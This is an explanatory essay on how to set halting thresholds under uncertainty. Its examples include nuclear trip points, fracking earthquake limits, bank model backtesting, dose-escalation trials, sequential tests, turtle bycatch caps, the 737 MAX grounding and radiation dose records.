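Operators usually know what a false trip costs them and can estimate how often one happens. They seldom know how often a missed trip happens or how much harm it would do. Missed trips are so rare that past experience is little help in estimating their frequency. Forty years without one would be unsurprising whether the true rate were one in a hundred years or one in a thousand. The harm is also uncertain, because it may include deaths, the evacuation of a town and the closure of similar plants elsewhere. An operator who guesses at the frequency or the harm has a reason to guess low, since other people would bear much of the harm.

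The nuclear method largely avoids the problem by leaving costs out. Its 95% standard for instrument error is the same whether a false trip costs a thousand dollars or a million. This may give a worse trip point than a perfectly informed cost calculation would, but there is a strong practical argument for the method, because a regulator can check the work without deciding how much a nuclear accident would cost.

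A fixed percentage still involves a choice between the two errors, as the rules for testing instruments show. At intervals, technicians measure the value at which a channel trips and compare it with the earlier setting. A narrow tolerance catches more faulty instruments but also flags more sound ones. The NRC draft proposed a tolerance that would wrongly flag 5% of sound instruments, which the staff considered an appropriate balance without estimating the consequences of either error. To be cautious when setting a trip point, engineers should overestimate the instrument's errors, because that lowers the trip point. For testing, the draft reversed this approach and called for underestimating the instrument's normal drift, because a generous tolerance could hide a fault.

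### Harm that continues after the halt

Once the rods are in, a reactor's power falls quickly, so engineers can calculate how far it will overshoot. Overshoot is harder to calculate for earthquakes caused by fluid injection. In hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, a company pumps water into shale at high pressure to crack it and release gas. Some geothermal projects use a similar method to open paths through hot rock. The pressure can reduce the friction that keeps a fault from slipping. After the pumps stop, the pressure continues to spread through the rock and may reach a fault days or weeks later.

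Regulators usually manage the risk of earthquakes from underground injection with a traffic-light rule, which engineers first devised for a geothermal project in El Salvador. Below a certain magnitude the light is green and injection continues. At amber the operator proceeds with caution, perhaps at a lower rate, and at red it stops. In the UK, amber began at local magnitude 0 and red at 0.5. Local magnitude is based on how far the ground moves at nearby seismometers. Zero is an arbitrary point on the scale, so very small earthquakes have negative magnitudes. Each whole unit represents ten times as much ground movement at the same distance and about 32 times as much energy.

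The UK rule followed two earthquakes in 2011, of magnitudes 2.3 and 1.5, at Preese Hall in Lancashire, where Cuadrilla had carried out its first frack. Consultants for the company then proposed a red light, using a calculation much like the first step for a reactor. According to Drill or Drop's *The shadow of Preese Hall over UK fracking regulations* (2018), an article on a specialist news site, they took 2.6 as the largest acceptable magnitude and subtracted 0.9, the most they expected magnitudes to grow after injection ended, which gave a red light of 1.7.

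A 2012 review for the government agreed that a magnitude 2.6 earthquake was unlikely to cause structural damage. But the review objected that people nearby would feel it strongly, and that the smaller earthquake at Preese Hall had deformed the well. It recommended a red light at magnitude 0.5, which the government adopted.

The consultants did not allow for measurement error in their subtraction, although uncertainty about the local rock and the seismic stations can change an estimated magnitude by one unit or more. If they had subtracted another unit for this error, as the nuclear method would require, the red-light threshold would have been magnitude 0.7 instead of 1.7. The reviewers did not derive their figure of 0.5 this way, but it seems less odd when compared with 0.7.

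Cuadrilla resumed fracking in 2018 at another Lancashire site, Preston New Road. On 21 August 2019, while the company was working on its second well there, a magnitude 1.6 earthquake occurred, far above the red-light threshold. Cuadrilla injected again before stopping on 23 August. On 26 August, more than two days after injection stopped, a magnitude 2.9 earthquake shook the area, and residents reported damage to their homes. It was the largest earthquake that fracking has caused in the UK, and the government suspended fracking in England that November.

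Two geothermal projects had already shown the same pattern. At Basel in Switzerland, in December 2006, the operators stopped injecting after a magnitude 2.6 earthquake exceeded their own limit. Later that day, a magnitude 3.4 earthquake damaged buildings. The operators then opened the well to let water flow back out and reduce the pressure. At Pohang in South Korea, a magnitude 5.5 earthquake injured dozens of people in November 2017, about two months after the last injection. A commission set up by the government later concluded that the project had triggered it.

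| Site | Largest earthquake before injection ended | Largest afterwards | Increase | Time after the last injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel, 2006 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 0.8 | Hours |
| Preston New Road, 2019 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 1.3 | Two to three days |
| Pohang, 2017 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.3 | About two months |

The Pohang figures use a different magnitude scale from the others, so the increases are only roughly comparable. Still, the consultants' allowance of 0.9 would have covered only Basel. An allowance of two units would have covered Preston New Road as well.

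These cases are famous because the largest earthquake came late, so they make such growth look more common than it is. In a wider comparison of fracking sites, magnitudes increased after injection in only about a quarter of cases, by 1.6 at most. Magnitudes also jumped suddenly from one earthquake to the next during injection, mostly by less than two units. A regulator that wants to be fairly sure of avoiding a given magnitude may therefore have to set the red light as much as two units below it. For the 2.6 that Cuadrilla's consultants considered acceptable, a two-unit margin gives 0.6, very close to the British rule. With a margin that wide, most halts would interrupt wells where no larger earthquake was going to happen.

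The Pohang earthquake suggests that for some sites no red light is low enough. The injected water reached a large fault that was already close to slipping. The size of the earthquake depended mainly on the fault, and much of the energy came from stress that had built up naturally. The smaller earthquakes before it gave some warning, but they did not limit how large a later one could be. A reactor's trip point can be set by subtracting the possible growth from the limit, but this method doesn't work where the growth has no known bound. In that case, finding such faults and not injecting near them protects better than any trip point.

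### Was 0.5 too strict?

Cuadrilla and others in the industry argued that a red light at magnitude 0.5 stopped work over earthquakes that nobody could feel, and that the repeated halts kept the company from fracturing its wells as planned. They could point to Alberta, Canada, where the red light is at magnitude 4. An earthquake of that size moves the ground about 3,000 times as much as one of magnitude 0.5.

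Brian Baptie, a seismologist who co-wrote the 2012 review and was partly responsible for the rule, also supported revisiting the limit. In January 2019, seven months before the magnitude 2.9 earthquake, he told Drill or Drop (2019) that the regulations were "really quite conservative" and that a limit of around 1.5 was worth considering. He said that people would not widely feel an earthquake of that size and that the risk of such small events damaging a well was negligible.

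A trip point, unlike a safety limit, is supposed to act while conditions are still harmless, so the fact that nobody feels a magnitude 0.5 earthquake doesn't by itself show that the red light is set too low. A reactor at 106% power is not in danger either. A better objection is that earthquakes of magnitude 0.5 are poor predictors of larger ones, so halting at that level prevents little harm and stops a lot of work.

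The events of August 2019 don't settle this. The industry can say that the strict limit was in force and didn't prevent the larger earthquake. Its critics can reply that the consultants' limit of 1.7 would have let injection continue without a pause after the earthquake of 1.6. A limit of 1.5 would have required a halt then, but the company injected for the last time two days later anyway. Nobody knows whether the larger earthquake would have happened if Cuadrilla had stopped for good on the 21st, so the case may be better evidence about the decision to resume than about the limit that triggered the halt.

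The comparison with Alberta is weaker than it looks, because much of the fracking there takes place far from towns, where the same earthquake does less harm. *A strategy for choosing red-light thresholds to manage hydraulic fracturing induced seismicity* accounts for this by simulating how far magnitudes might grow, how the ground would carry the shaking, and how many people would feel it or suffer damage in several gas-producing regions of North America. A regulator can then set the red light to keep the expected nuisance and damage within a chosen tolerance. This method is closer to the expected-cost rule than the nuclear method is, and it would justify a lower red light in Lancashire than in an empty part of Alberta. But it wouldn't settle the dispute over 0.5, because the regulator has to choose the tolerance first, and Cuadrilla and local residents were unlikely to agree on how much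 shaking was acceptable.

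## How many incidents should stop an activity

Seismometers recorded every small earthquake near Cuadrilla's wells, so the regulator always had a reading to compare with the red-light threshold. In many other activities, the only measurement is a count of incidents, which for most operators is zero or one. A regulator then has to decide whether a single incident was bad luck or a sign that the true rate is too high.

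Suppose a regulator will tolerate 0.01 serious incidents a month at a chemical plant, or about one every eight years, but considers 0.1 a month unacceptable. If incidents happen independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of at least one in *t* months is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). Over a year, that chance is 11% at the tolerable rate and 70% at the unacceptable rate. An incident is therefore evidence that a plant's rate is unacceptable, but about one in nine plants with a tolerable rate will also have an incident in a year.

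| The regulator halts the plant at | Chance of a halt within a year at the tolerable rate | Chance of a halt within a year at the bad rate |
|---|---|---|
| The first incident | 11% | 70% |
| The second incident | 0.7% | 34% |
| The third incident | 0.03% | 12% |

Waiting for a second incident nearly eliminates false trips, but two-thirds of the bad plants then run for the whole year.

The regulator also needs to know how common bad plants are. If one plant in ten has the bad rate, a plant with at least one incident in the year has a 41% chance of being bad, and a plant with two or more has an 85% chance. So a regulator who halts at the first incident will halt a good plant more often than a bad one. That policy can still be right, because under the expected-cost rule for trip points, a 41% chance justifies a halt if leaving a bad plant running does more than about one and a half times as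 much harm as halting a good one. These figures assume that every incident enters the record.

### Why bank supervisors use three zones

Bank supervisors have more data because they can check a bank's risk model every trading day. The model forecasts a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. When the actual loss is larger, supervisors count an "exception". An accurate model should produce an average of 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, or about a year.

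The Basel Committee sets international standards for bank supervision. Its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the odds for accurate and inaccurate models. The table below uses those odds and adds the chance that an accurate model reaches 13, calculated from the same assumptions.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Accurate model (losses exceed the forecast on 1% of days) | On 2% of days | On 3% of days | On 5% of days |
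|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 10.8% | 56% | 87% | 99.5% |
| 10 or more | 0.03% | 3% | 22% | 80% |
| 13 or more | 0.0002% | 0.2% | 4% | 48% |

A threshold of five would wrongly reject about one accurate model in nine. A threshold of ten would almost never do so, but it would accept 78% of the models that are wrong three times as often as they should be. The Committee rejected a single threshold because no number keeps both errors low.

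It chose three zones instead. Up to four exceptions put a bank in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone (called yellow in older versions) and ten or more in the red zone. Supervisors set the capital a bank must hold against losses by multiplying the model's figure by a number that rises from 1.5 in the green zone to 1.7 at five exceptions, 1.92 at nine and 2 at ten. In the red zone, they may also forbid the bank to use the model.

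The step from 1.5 to 1.7 roughly corrects the shortfall that five exceptions suggest. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model covers 98% of days, not 99%. If daily results followed a bell curve, the forecasts would have to be about 13% larger to reach 99%, and 1.7 is about 13% more than 1.5. A threshold with a 10.8% rate of false trips would be indefensible if five exceptions shut the bank, but it is much easier to defend when a bank with an accurate model and an unlucky year faces only a modest penalty.

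A later rule, in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, comes closer to a halt. A trading desk with more than 12 exceptions in the latest 12 months can go on trading, but it loses permission to use its own model and must calculate its capital by a standard formula. The high limit protects desks with accurate models, which matters because a bank can have dozens of desks. If a bank had 50 desks with accurate models, about five would wrongly lose permission every year under a limit of five exceptions, and practically none would under the limit of 12. However, a desk whose losses exceed the forecast five times as often as they should would still pass about half the time, although a second limit, on a less extreme forecast, may catch some of these desks.

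Under the same rules, a day counts as an exception if the bank can't produce the figures for it, so a bank can't avoid an exception by losing its data. The method is weaker in assuming that days are independent. Large losses tend to cluster when markets are in turmoil, and a model that is accurate over a decade could easily have five exceptions in one bad month, so the 10.8% is probably too low for real banks.

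### Three patients at a time

Doctors who test a new cancer drug for the first time have far fewer observations than a bank, and each one is a patient. Many such trials use the 3+3 rule, in which doctors start by giving a dose to three patients. If none has a serious side effect, they move to a higher dose. If two or three do, they stop raising the dose. If exactly one does, they treat three more patients at the same dose and go higher only if none of those three has one.

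Consider a dose that causes a serious side effect in 30% of patients. The chance that all three patients escape is 0.7³ = 0.343. The chance that exactly one is affected is 3 × 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.441, and the next three must then all escape. The dose passes with probability

0.343 + 0.441 × 0.343 = 0.494

or 49%, so the rule does about as well as a coin toss at stopping it. A dose toxic to half of patients still passes 17% of the time, and one toxic to only 10% fails 9% of the time.

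A stricter rule would not help much. If the doctors stopped at the first serious side effect among three patients, the 30% dose would still pass 34% of the time, and the 10% dose would fail 27% of the time. With so few patients, any rule produces many mistakes, and the main way to reduce them is to treat more people at doses that may be dangerous. In its defense, the 3+3 rule limits how many patients a bad dose harms before the doctors stop, and later trials, with more patients, can catch some of the doses that pass by luck.

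### Updating the evidence after every incident

Both the bank test and the 3+3 rule wait for a batch of results of a fixed size. Abraham Wald, a statistician who worked on American military problems during the Second World War, devised a test that people can update after every event. For incidents over time, it keeps a running score:

*S* = *n* ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀)*t*

Here *n* is the number of incidents so far, *t* is the time in months, λ₀ is the tolerable rate and λ₁ is the bad rate. For the chemical plant, where these rates are 0.01 and 0.1 a month, each incident adds 2.30 to the score and each month subtracts 0.09. The score is the logarithm of how many times more probable the plant's record is at the bad rate than at the tolerable rate.

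The regulator halts the plant if the score reaches an upper boundary and accepts it as safe if the score falls to a lower one. Both boundaries depend on the error rates the regulator will tolerate. If a tolerable plant should have at most about a 5% chance of being halted, and a bad one at most about a 10% chance of being accepted, Wald's approximation gives boundaries of 2.89 and −2.25. One incident adds only 2.30, so it is never enough for a halt. Two are enough if the second happens within 19 months of the start. A plant with no incidents is accepted after 25 months.

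A regulator who accepts a 10% chance of a false trip can lower the upper boundary to 2.20, and a single incident in the first month would then halt the plant. A first incident after two years would not, because the months without incidents count in the plant's favour.

Those quiet months become a problem if the regulator keeps updating the score after the plant has passed. After ten years without an incident, the score would be −10.8, and it would take six incidents in quick succession to reach the upper boundary, even if a new manager had just dismantled the plant's safety programme. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, prevents this by never letting the score fall below zero, so the first incident always takes it to 2.30. The upper boundary is still 2.89, so a second incident within 19 months of the first stops the plant.

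In this example, CUSUM works almost exactly like a limit of two incidents in a rolling 19-month window. The window is easier to explain to a plant manager, but the CUSUM arithmetic is still useful for choosing its length. A plant at the bad rate would reach the limit in a little under two years on average, and a plant at the tolerable rate would have a false trip roughly once in fifty years. Because CUSUM runs indefinitely, even an excellent plant will eventually trip it.

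### When every incident is itself the harm

Some incident limits are not based on estimating a rate. The Hawaii shallow-set longline fishery catches swordfish on long lines of baited hooks, which also snag loggerhead and leatherback sea turtles. In 2004 the US government introduced yearly caps on the number of turtles the whole fleet could snag. The first caps were 17 loggerheads and 16 leatherbacks, and every vessel had to carry an observer, according to the minutes of the Western Pacific Fishery Management Council (2019), which helps manage the fishery. If the fleet reached either cap, the government would close the fishery for the rest of the calendar year.

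The loss to the species is the same whether the sixteenth leatherback is caught through bad luck or careless fishing. The cap therefore limits cumulative harm, as a radiation dose limit does, and nobody has to show that the fleet's underlying rate has risen. It measures that harm indirectly, by counting turtles that vessels hook or entangle, most of which survive. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Pacific Island Fisheries; Sea Turtle Limits in the Hawaii Shallow-Set Longline Fishery* (2020) estimates that 21 leatherback encounters a year would cause three deaths. The agency judged that this number would not endanger the species' survival and set the cap at 16, about a quarter lower.

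The loggerhead cap rose to 46 in 2010 and went back to 17 in 2011 under a court order. Officials raised it again in 2012, and another court order cut it from 34 to 17 at the start of 2019, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Loggerhead Interactions in the Hawaiʻi Shallow-set Pelagic Longline Fishery*. The government removed the cap in 2020 after concluding that the species did not currently need it.

In its place the government added limits of five loggerheads or two leatherbacks per fishing trip. A fleet-wide cap gives one captain little reason to be careful, because a closure affects careful and careless crews alike. Encounters were also spread very unevenly across trips. In 2018, the record year for loggerhead encounters, 16% of trips accounted for 58% of them. Government scientists calculated that a limit of five per trip would have cut that year's total by 30%, even if no crew had changed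 its behaviour.

A vessel that reaches a trip limit must return to port and may not resume this kind of fishing for five days. Including the journey, it goes at least seven to ten days without fishing, during which the conditions that brought turtles and hooks together may pass. A vessel that reaches a limit twice in a year may not resume this kind of fishing until the next year. Trips can cost a lot before the crew catches any fish, so the Fisheries Service expects captains to move away after the first few turtles.

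Critics told the agency that the trip limits were too high and would let a few crews do most of the damage. Their concern was reasonable for leatherbacks, since eight trips with two each would close the whole fishery. The agency answered that the trip limit supplements the cap of 16 and does not replace it. Loggerheads, however, no longer have a cap in addition to the trip limit. If the fleet exceeds the number the government has authorised, officials must review the fishery's effect on the species, but the boats don't automatically stop.

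### The first crash or the second

Halting Boeing 737 MAX flights after the first crash instead of the second would have saved 157 lives. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused software called MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counteract it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so few pilots knew it existed.

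The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent airlines an emergency directive in November on how pilots should respond. In December its staff estimated that leaving the software unchanged would lead to more than 15 further fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, with over 2,900 deaths, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff. This assumed 4,800 aircraft and a lifetime of 30 years, though Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives the lifetime as 45 years. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying and expected Boeing to fix the software by July 2019.

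The decision in December concerned only the seven months until the fix, so the case for grounding was weaker than the figure of 15 crashes suggests. If the risk is spread evenly, 15 crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 350 aircraft flying for seven months would accumulate roughly 200 aircraft-years, so the chance of a crash before the fix was about 2%. Under the expected-cost rule, grounding was justified only if a crash was about 50 times as costly as the grounding, and people could reasonably have disagreed about whether it was.

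The estimate depended on a guess by the FAA's staff that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react correctly when MCAS misfired. If the true figure was one in ten, the chance of a crash before July was about 20%. Boeing had evidence that the guess was optimistic. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. The company has found no record of telling the FAA. The Columbian, reporting on a later independent review of the FAA's method, describes very precise probabilities that rested on subjective judgements.

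On 10 March 2019 a second 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after take-off. By then Boeing had delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft. Within two days China, Britain, France and many other countries had grounded it. The FAA said on the evening of 12 March that its review provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". It grounded the aircraft the next day, after Boeing showed officials that the two flights had followed similar paths and that a part found in the wreckage was in a position that allows MCAS to act.

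Two crashes of the 737 MAX were much stronger evidence of a problem than one. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* quotes an unofficial industry estimate of two catastrophic accidents per million flights at the time of the grounding, which implies that the fleet had made about a million flights. If an acceptable airliner has one fatal crash in ten million flights, it has about a 10% chance of at least one crash in a million flights, and about a 0.5% chance of two or more. These figures are close to those for the chemical plant, and they show why a regulator who looked only at the count might wait after the first crash.

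But after the first crash the FAA had more to go on than a count, which leaves out causes. Investigators already knew that one faulty sensor could set off the MCAS software, which was in every aircraft of the type. The FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, told Congress that the agency had not known the root cause at the time of the December estimate, yet he later wrote that it had known about the sensor and MCAS. A single crash is much stronger evidence of danger when its cause is known and still present in other aircraft, so there was a good case for grounding in November or December, even without hindsight.

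The FAA argued that pilots are part of the system and that its directive told them what to do. Ali Bahrami, its head of safety, said the design had always relied on pilots to intervene. This argument would have been more convincing if the directive had mentioned MCAS, but the FAA removed the name from the draft because it feared an unfamiliar term would confuse crews in an emergency.

The FAA's three-day delay after the second crash is harder to defend. Airlinerwatch (2023), citing an investigation by the transport department's inspector general, reports that some FAA engineers recommended grounding because the crashes looked alike. One of them drafted an analysis that put the risk of deaths at 13 times the agency's standard, but managers never reviewed it because it lacked detailed flight data. The inspector general found that waiting for such data was normal practice at the FAA but called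 its processes "outdated", according to CNN (2023).

Waiting for data makes sense when a halt is expensive and hard to undo. A three-day grounding would have been inexpensive and easy to reverse, and the FAA could have lifted it if the second crash had turned out to have another cause. According to 2LT, the actual grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing more than $20 billion, but most of that time went into finding and fixing real faults. The FAA lifted it in November 2020, after changes to the software and pilot training.

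### What a clean record can prove

Before the Lion Air crash, the 737 MAX had carried passengers for 17 months without a fatal accident. A record like this can be used to estimate an upper limit on the incident rate. If the chance of an incident in each trial is *p*, the chance of none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* trials without an incident, one can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

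An airliner with 300,000 flights and no crashes could therefore still have a true rate of one crash in 100,000 flights, a hundred times the acceptable rate of one in ten million in the earlier example. To demonstrate the acceptable rate, it would need 30 million flights without a crash. The chemical plant would need 30 months without an incident to rule out the bad rate of 0.1 a month, but 25 years to show that its rate was below the tolerable 0.01 a month. Even then, the result would apply only to the plant as it had been. If the plant installed a new control system, the old record would be weak evidence of how safe it was with that system.

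The more severe an event is, the lower the rate people will tolerate, and the longer they must go without one to show that the rate is that low. For the worst events, nobody will ever have a long enough record, and the first good evidence about the rate may be the event itself.

### Why some events should halt an activity at once

Severity also changes how much evidence a halt requires. In the reactor example, where a missed trip was a thousand times worse than a false one, a halt was worthwhile even at a one-in-a-thousand chance that it was needed. A single incident, even one that could well be bad luck, will usually raise the probability of another above that level. Waiting for a second incident to be sure is reasonable for minor chemical spills, which do little harm, but not for plane crashes, where the second incident could kill another planeload of people.

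A tripwire also suits events that show a trusted safeguard does not work, whatever their rate and even if they hurt no one. If a reactor crosses its safety limit when the plant's safety case had ruled that out, either the safety case or the equipment was wrong. One crossing is enough to show this, without a test of statistical significance.

Severity depends partly on luck. The same fault can kill hundreds of people one day and nobody the next, so a threshold that counts deaths will halt some operators and leave others with equally poor safeguards running. This is a good reason to define the threshold by the failure instead of the harm. When Boeing's test pilot lost control of the simulated aircraft in 2012, there were no deaths to count. But the result would have triggered a rule that stopped the certification of any flight software after a trained pilot failed to recover from a single fault,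 six years before the Lion Air crash.

Engineers use simulators to find failures, and a rule that stopped the programme after every failure would give them a reason to run gentler tests. The rule would have to apply only to a narrow kind of failure, such as one that a single broken sensor can cause and that the crew can't reliably correct. Other failures would count towards a numerical threshold.

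## How violations go unrecorded

Many incidents never enter the record, although the odds for the chemical plant assumed that all of them do. People hide some, but an honest employer with a sound instrument will also miss violations because measurements vary.

Suppose the law limits a worker's dose to 20 mSv a year, and a worker has received 21. The worker wears a dosimeter, a small device that measures dose, and its readings follow a bell curve centred on the true dose with a standard deviation of 2 mSv. The limit is half a standard deviation below the true dose, so 31% of the time the reading will fall below the limit and the record will show a legal dose.

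Now suppose the worker wears two such dosimeters with independent errors, and the employer keeps the lower reading. The violation enters the record only if both devices read 20 or more, and the probability of that is

0.69 × 0.69 = 0.48

so the employer misses it 52% of the time. With five dosimeters the figure would be 84%.

| What the employer records | Missed trip, if the true dose is 21 | False trip, if the true dose is 19 |
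|---|---|---|
| One dosimeter, chosen in advance | 31% | 31% |
| The lower of two | 52% | 10% |
| The average of two | 24% | 24% |
| The higher of two | 10% | 52% |

Reaching 52% doesn't require anyone to lie, because an employer who throws out the higher reading may sincerely believe that it came from the faulty device. The same thing can happen whenever people repeat a test after a bad result but not after a good one.

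### How much error the standards accept

Real dosimeters can be much less accurate than the ones in the example. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) quotes an ICRP estimate that good laboratories can usually measure radiation to within about 10%. But in a workplace, specialists seldom know the radiation's energy or direction well, and a badge on the chest may read low if the source is behind the worker. In its guidance, the IAEA therefore accepts a recorded yearly dose near the limit that is up to 33% too low or 50% too high, at 95% confidence.

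A worker who received 24 mSv could then have a recorded dose of 16 to 36 mSv. If the errors follow a bell curve on a proportional scale, the recorded dose will be below 20 mSv about one time in five. A true dose of 30 mSv could be recorded as 20.

Random error alone would not produce so wide a range. The guidance also quotes a recommendation that a standard deviation of 30% is acceptable for a single measurement. If a worker receives 2 mSv a month and wears a new badge each month, the errors partly cancel, and the yearly total has a standard deviation of about 2.1 mSv. A true yearly dose of 24 mSv would then be measured as less than 20 mSv less than 3% of the time. Much of the wider tolerance is for errors that repeat from month to month and so do not cancel. For example, a badge may respond weakly to the kind of radiation at a particular plant, which affects everybody who works there.

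The nuclear setpoint method would subtract the measurement error from the limit. To be nearly sure that nobody truly exceeded 20 mSv, an employer would have to stop people at a recorded dose of 13.3 mSv, and most of those stopped would not have exceeded the limit. This is probably not worth doing. On the linear model, the 4 mSv between 20 and 24 adds about 2 in 10,000 to the risk of dying of cancer, so failing to stop someone within that range does little harm to that person. Correcting a repeated error is easier to justify, because the error affects the whole workforce year after year.

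### Doses off either end of the scale

Every instrument has a smallest dose it can detect. If a laboratory enters anything under 0.1 mSv as zero, a worker who receives just under that amount every month will finish the year with almost 1.2 mSv missing from the record.

The IAEA's guidance limits this loss by tying the smallest dose that must be recorded to the time the badge is worn:

*R* = 1 mSv × (months worn ÷ 12)

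For a monthly badge, *R* is about 0.08 mSv. If the badges can detect *R*, no more than about 1 mSv a year can go unrecorded, however often the employer changes them. But unlike *R*, a badge's detection limit does not shrink with the period. Switching to weekly badges would give earlier warning of large doses, but if the badges still could not detect less than 0.1 mSv, up to 5.2 mSv a year could go unrecorded, about a quarter of the annual dose limit.

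Entering zero also biases the record downwards. The laboratory could enter half the detection limit instead, which would be closer on average for people who regularly receive small doses but would record a dose for people who received none. The missing 1 mSv hardly matters for a worker with a limit of 20 mSv, but it could be the entire yearly limit for a member of the public, which is 1 mSv.

Instruments also have a maximum reading, and a needle at the top of the scale shows only that the true level is at least that high. When a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant exploded on 26 April 1986, the meters available to the radiation staff stopped at 1,000 microroentgens a second, or 3.6 roentgens an hour. The roentgen is an older unit of exposure to gamma rays. Zerkalo's *The Two Realities*, a journalistic account, also reports that staff found one meter with a range of up to 1,000 roentgens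 an hour, but it failed. The dosimetrist on duty guessed that the true level was about 4 roentgens an hour, low enough for people to work for about five hours.

Later that morning Karpan, a physicist at the plant, borrowed a military meter and walked round the damaged unit. In *First days of the Chernobyl accident*, he recalls finding up to 50 roentgens an hour some 35 to 40 metres from the reactor and up to 200 beside one of the turbines. A person would receive 25 roentgens in seven and a half minutes at 200 roentgens an hour, compared with about seven hours at 3.6.

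A secret Soviet notice of the next day, in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Untitled notice on levels of radiation in Chernobyl NPP and steps taken* (1986), nevertheless gives the level at the third and fourth units as "up to 1000 microroentgens per second", without mentioning that the meters could read no higher. Because the figure matches the top of the meters' scale, the notice probably presents a minimum as a maximum. A further report in the Wilson Center Digital Archive (1986), dated 1 May, repeats the figure for the disaster zone, although it also gives 200 to 300 roentgens an hour above the reactor.

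A threshold above the top of a meter's scale can never trip. If the rule at Chernobyl had been to withdraw everybody at 5 roentgens an hour, the common meters would have shown their maximum of 3.6 and nobody would have been withdrawn. Some Geiger counters are worse, because a very strong field overwhelms them and the reading falls towards zero. The IAEA's guidance therefore calls for workplace monitors that stay high and off scale when radiation exceeds their range.

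### When two records disagree

Nuclear workers often wear both a passive badge, which a laboratory reads afterwards, and an electronic dosimeter, which shows a running total and sounds an alarm. The two commonly disagree even when neither is faulty, because the worker may have left one in a locker or the two may respond differently to the same radiation. An employer therefore needs to decide in advance which device gives the dose of record, the figure that counts legally, or it may end up choosing whichever reading is lower.

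A drawback of using the badge for a halting threshold is that its result comes late. If a worker passes the limit in the first week of the month, the employer may not find out until the badge comes back from the laboratory weeks later. With an electronic dosimeter, the employer can stop the worker the same day, so it makes sense to use the dosimeter for the halt and the badge for the record. But the employer then needs a rule for days when only one of them shows a dose at the limit.

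A violation can also go unrecorded when every record is accurate, because nobody adds the records up. A contractor who receives 15 mSv at one plant and 15 at another has received 30, but each employer's file shows a legal dose. US rules require an employer to reduce a worker's allowed dose by whatever the worker has already received elsewhere that year. This works only if the earlier employer's figures are complete and arrive in time.

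After the accident at Fukushima Daiichi, the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had gaps in its dose data and had to go back to original lists or ask each employer, according to *Future actions based on experiences such as exposure dose control at the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Plant*, by Japan's labour ministry (MHLW). TEPCO and its main contractors had also used different methods to estimate the dose from radioactive material inside the body. Two people who had inhaled the same amount of it could therefore have different doses on file because they worked for different companies. The ministry later recalculated those doses by a single method, according to *Lessons learned from radiation protection for emergency response* (2018).

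The British traffic-light rule for fracking has a similar problem with seismometers. One of the Preese Hall earthquakes had a magnitude of 1.5 on the national network, whose nearest station was about 80 km away, but 2.3 on a temporary station 1.5 km away. Butcher, Luckett and colleagues (2017), in *Local Magnitude Discrepancies for Near-Event Receivers*, trace such differences to the formula that converts ground movement into magnitude:

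*M* = log *A* + 0.95 log *r* + 0.00183*r* − 1.76

Here *A* is the ground movement in nanometres and *r* is the distance from the earthquake in kilometres. Seismologists had fitted the formula mostly to larger earthquakes more than 50 km away, whose waves travel through hard, deep rock. Waves that reach a nearby station travel mainly through softer sediment, which slows and weakens them differently.

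Butcher and colleagues used nearly 300 small earthquakes above a coal mine in Nottinghamshire to fit a formula for stations within 5 km:

*M* = log *A* + 1.17 log *r* + 0.0514*r* − 3.0

At a distance of 3 km, the terms after log *A* add up to −1.30 in the old formula and −2.29 in the new one. An earthquake with a magnitude of 0.5 under the old formula, just enough to trigger the red light, would therefore have a magnitude of about −0.5 under the new one.

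With the old formula, nearby stations exaggerate magnitudes and cause false trips. But if a regulator adopted the new formula and left the red light at 0.5, operators could continue after earthquakes that would previously have stopped them. For a station 3 km away, this would be like raising the red light to about 1.5. That may be the right result if the people who chose 0.5 were thinking of magnitudes from distant stations. Even so, residents could easily overlook this loosening of the rule because the published limit would not change.

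Checking small earthquakes against the national network can't settle the matter either, because that network reliably detects only those of about magnitude 2 and above. Almost every reading near 0.5 has to come from the nearby stations. The 5 km boundary is also a problem, because two stations on either side of it would differ by about 0.8 for the same earthquake if each used the formula for its side. Luckett, Ottemoller and colleagues, in *Extending local magnitude ML to short distances*, found that magnitudes were similarly exaggerated within 10 km in Britain, and found the same problem in Italy and Norway. They tested an extra term that would let one formula work for both near and distant stations.

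### Shared and covered dosimeters at Fukushima

The tsunami left only 320 of the Fukushima plant's 5,000 electronic dosimeters usable until 1 April 2011, according to *Relationship between haematological data and radiation doses of TEPCO workers before and after the FDNNP accident*. In some groups only the leader carried one, and the leader's reading was recorded as the dose for everyone in the group. Some of the March doses are estimates. Another plant then lent 640 dosimeters and TEPCO bought 100, so every worker could carry one.

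Recording the leader's reading for the whole group is reasonable if the group stays together, but radiation in a wrecked building can vary greatly within a few metres. If the leader received 10 mSv while directing the work from a doorway and a colleague at the pipe received 25 mSv, the record would show 10 mSv for both.

Doses from inhaled material took longer to establish. Specialists measure them with a whole-body counter, which detects radiation coming out of the person. Fukushima had too few counters, and the IAEA notes that the release had raised background radiation too high for the installed ones to measure internal doses properly. By mid-June, three months after the accident, TEPCO was explaining to the government why some workers had exceeded the dose limit, but a halt at that point was of little use to people who had inhaled the material in March.

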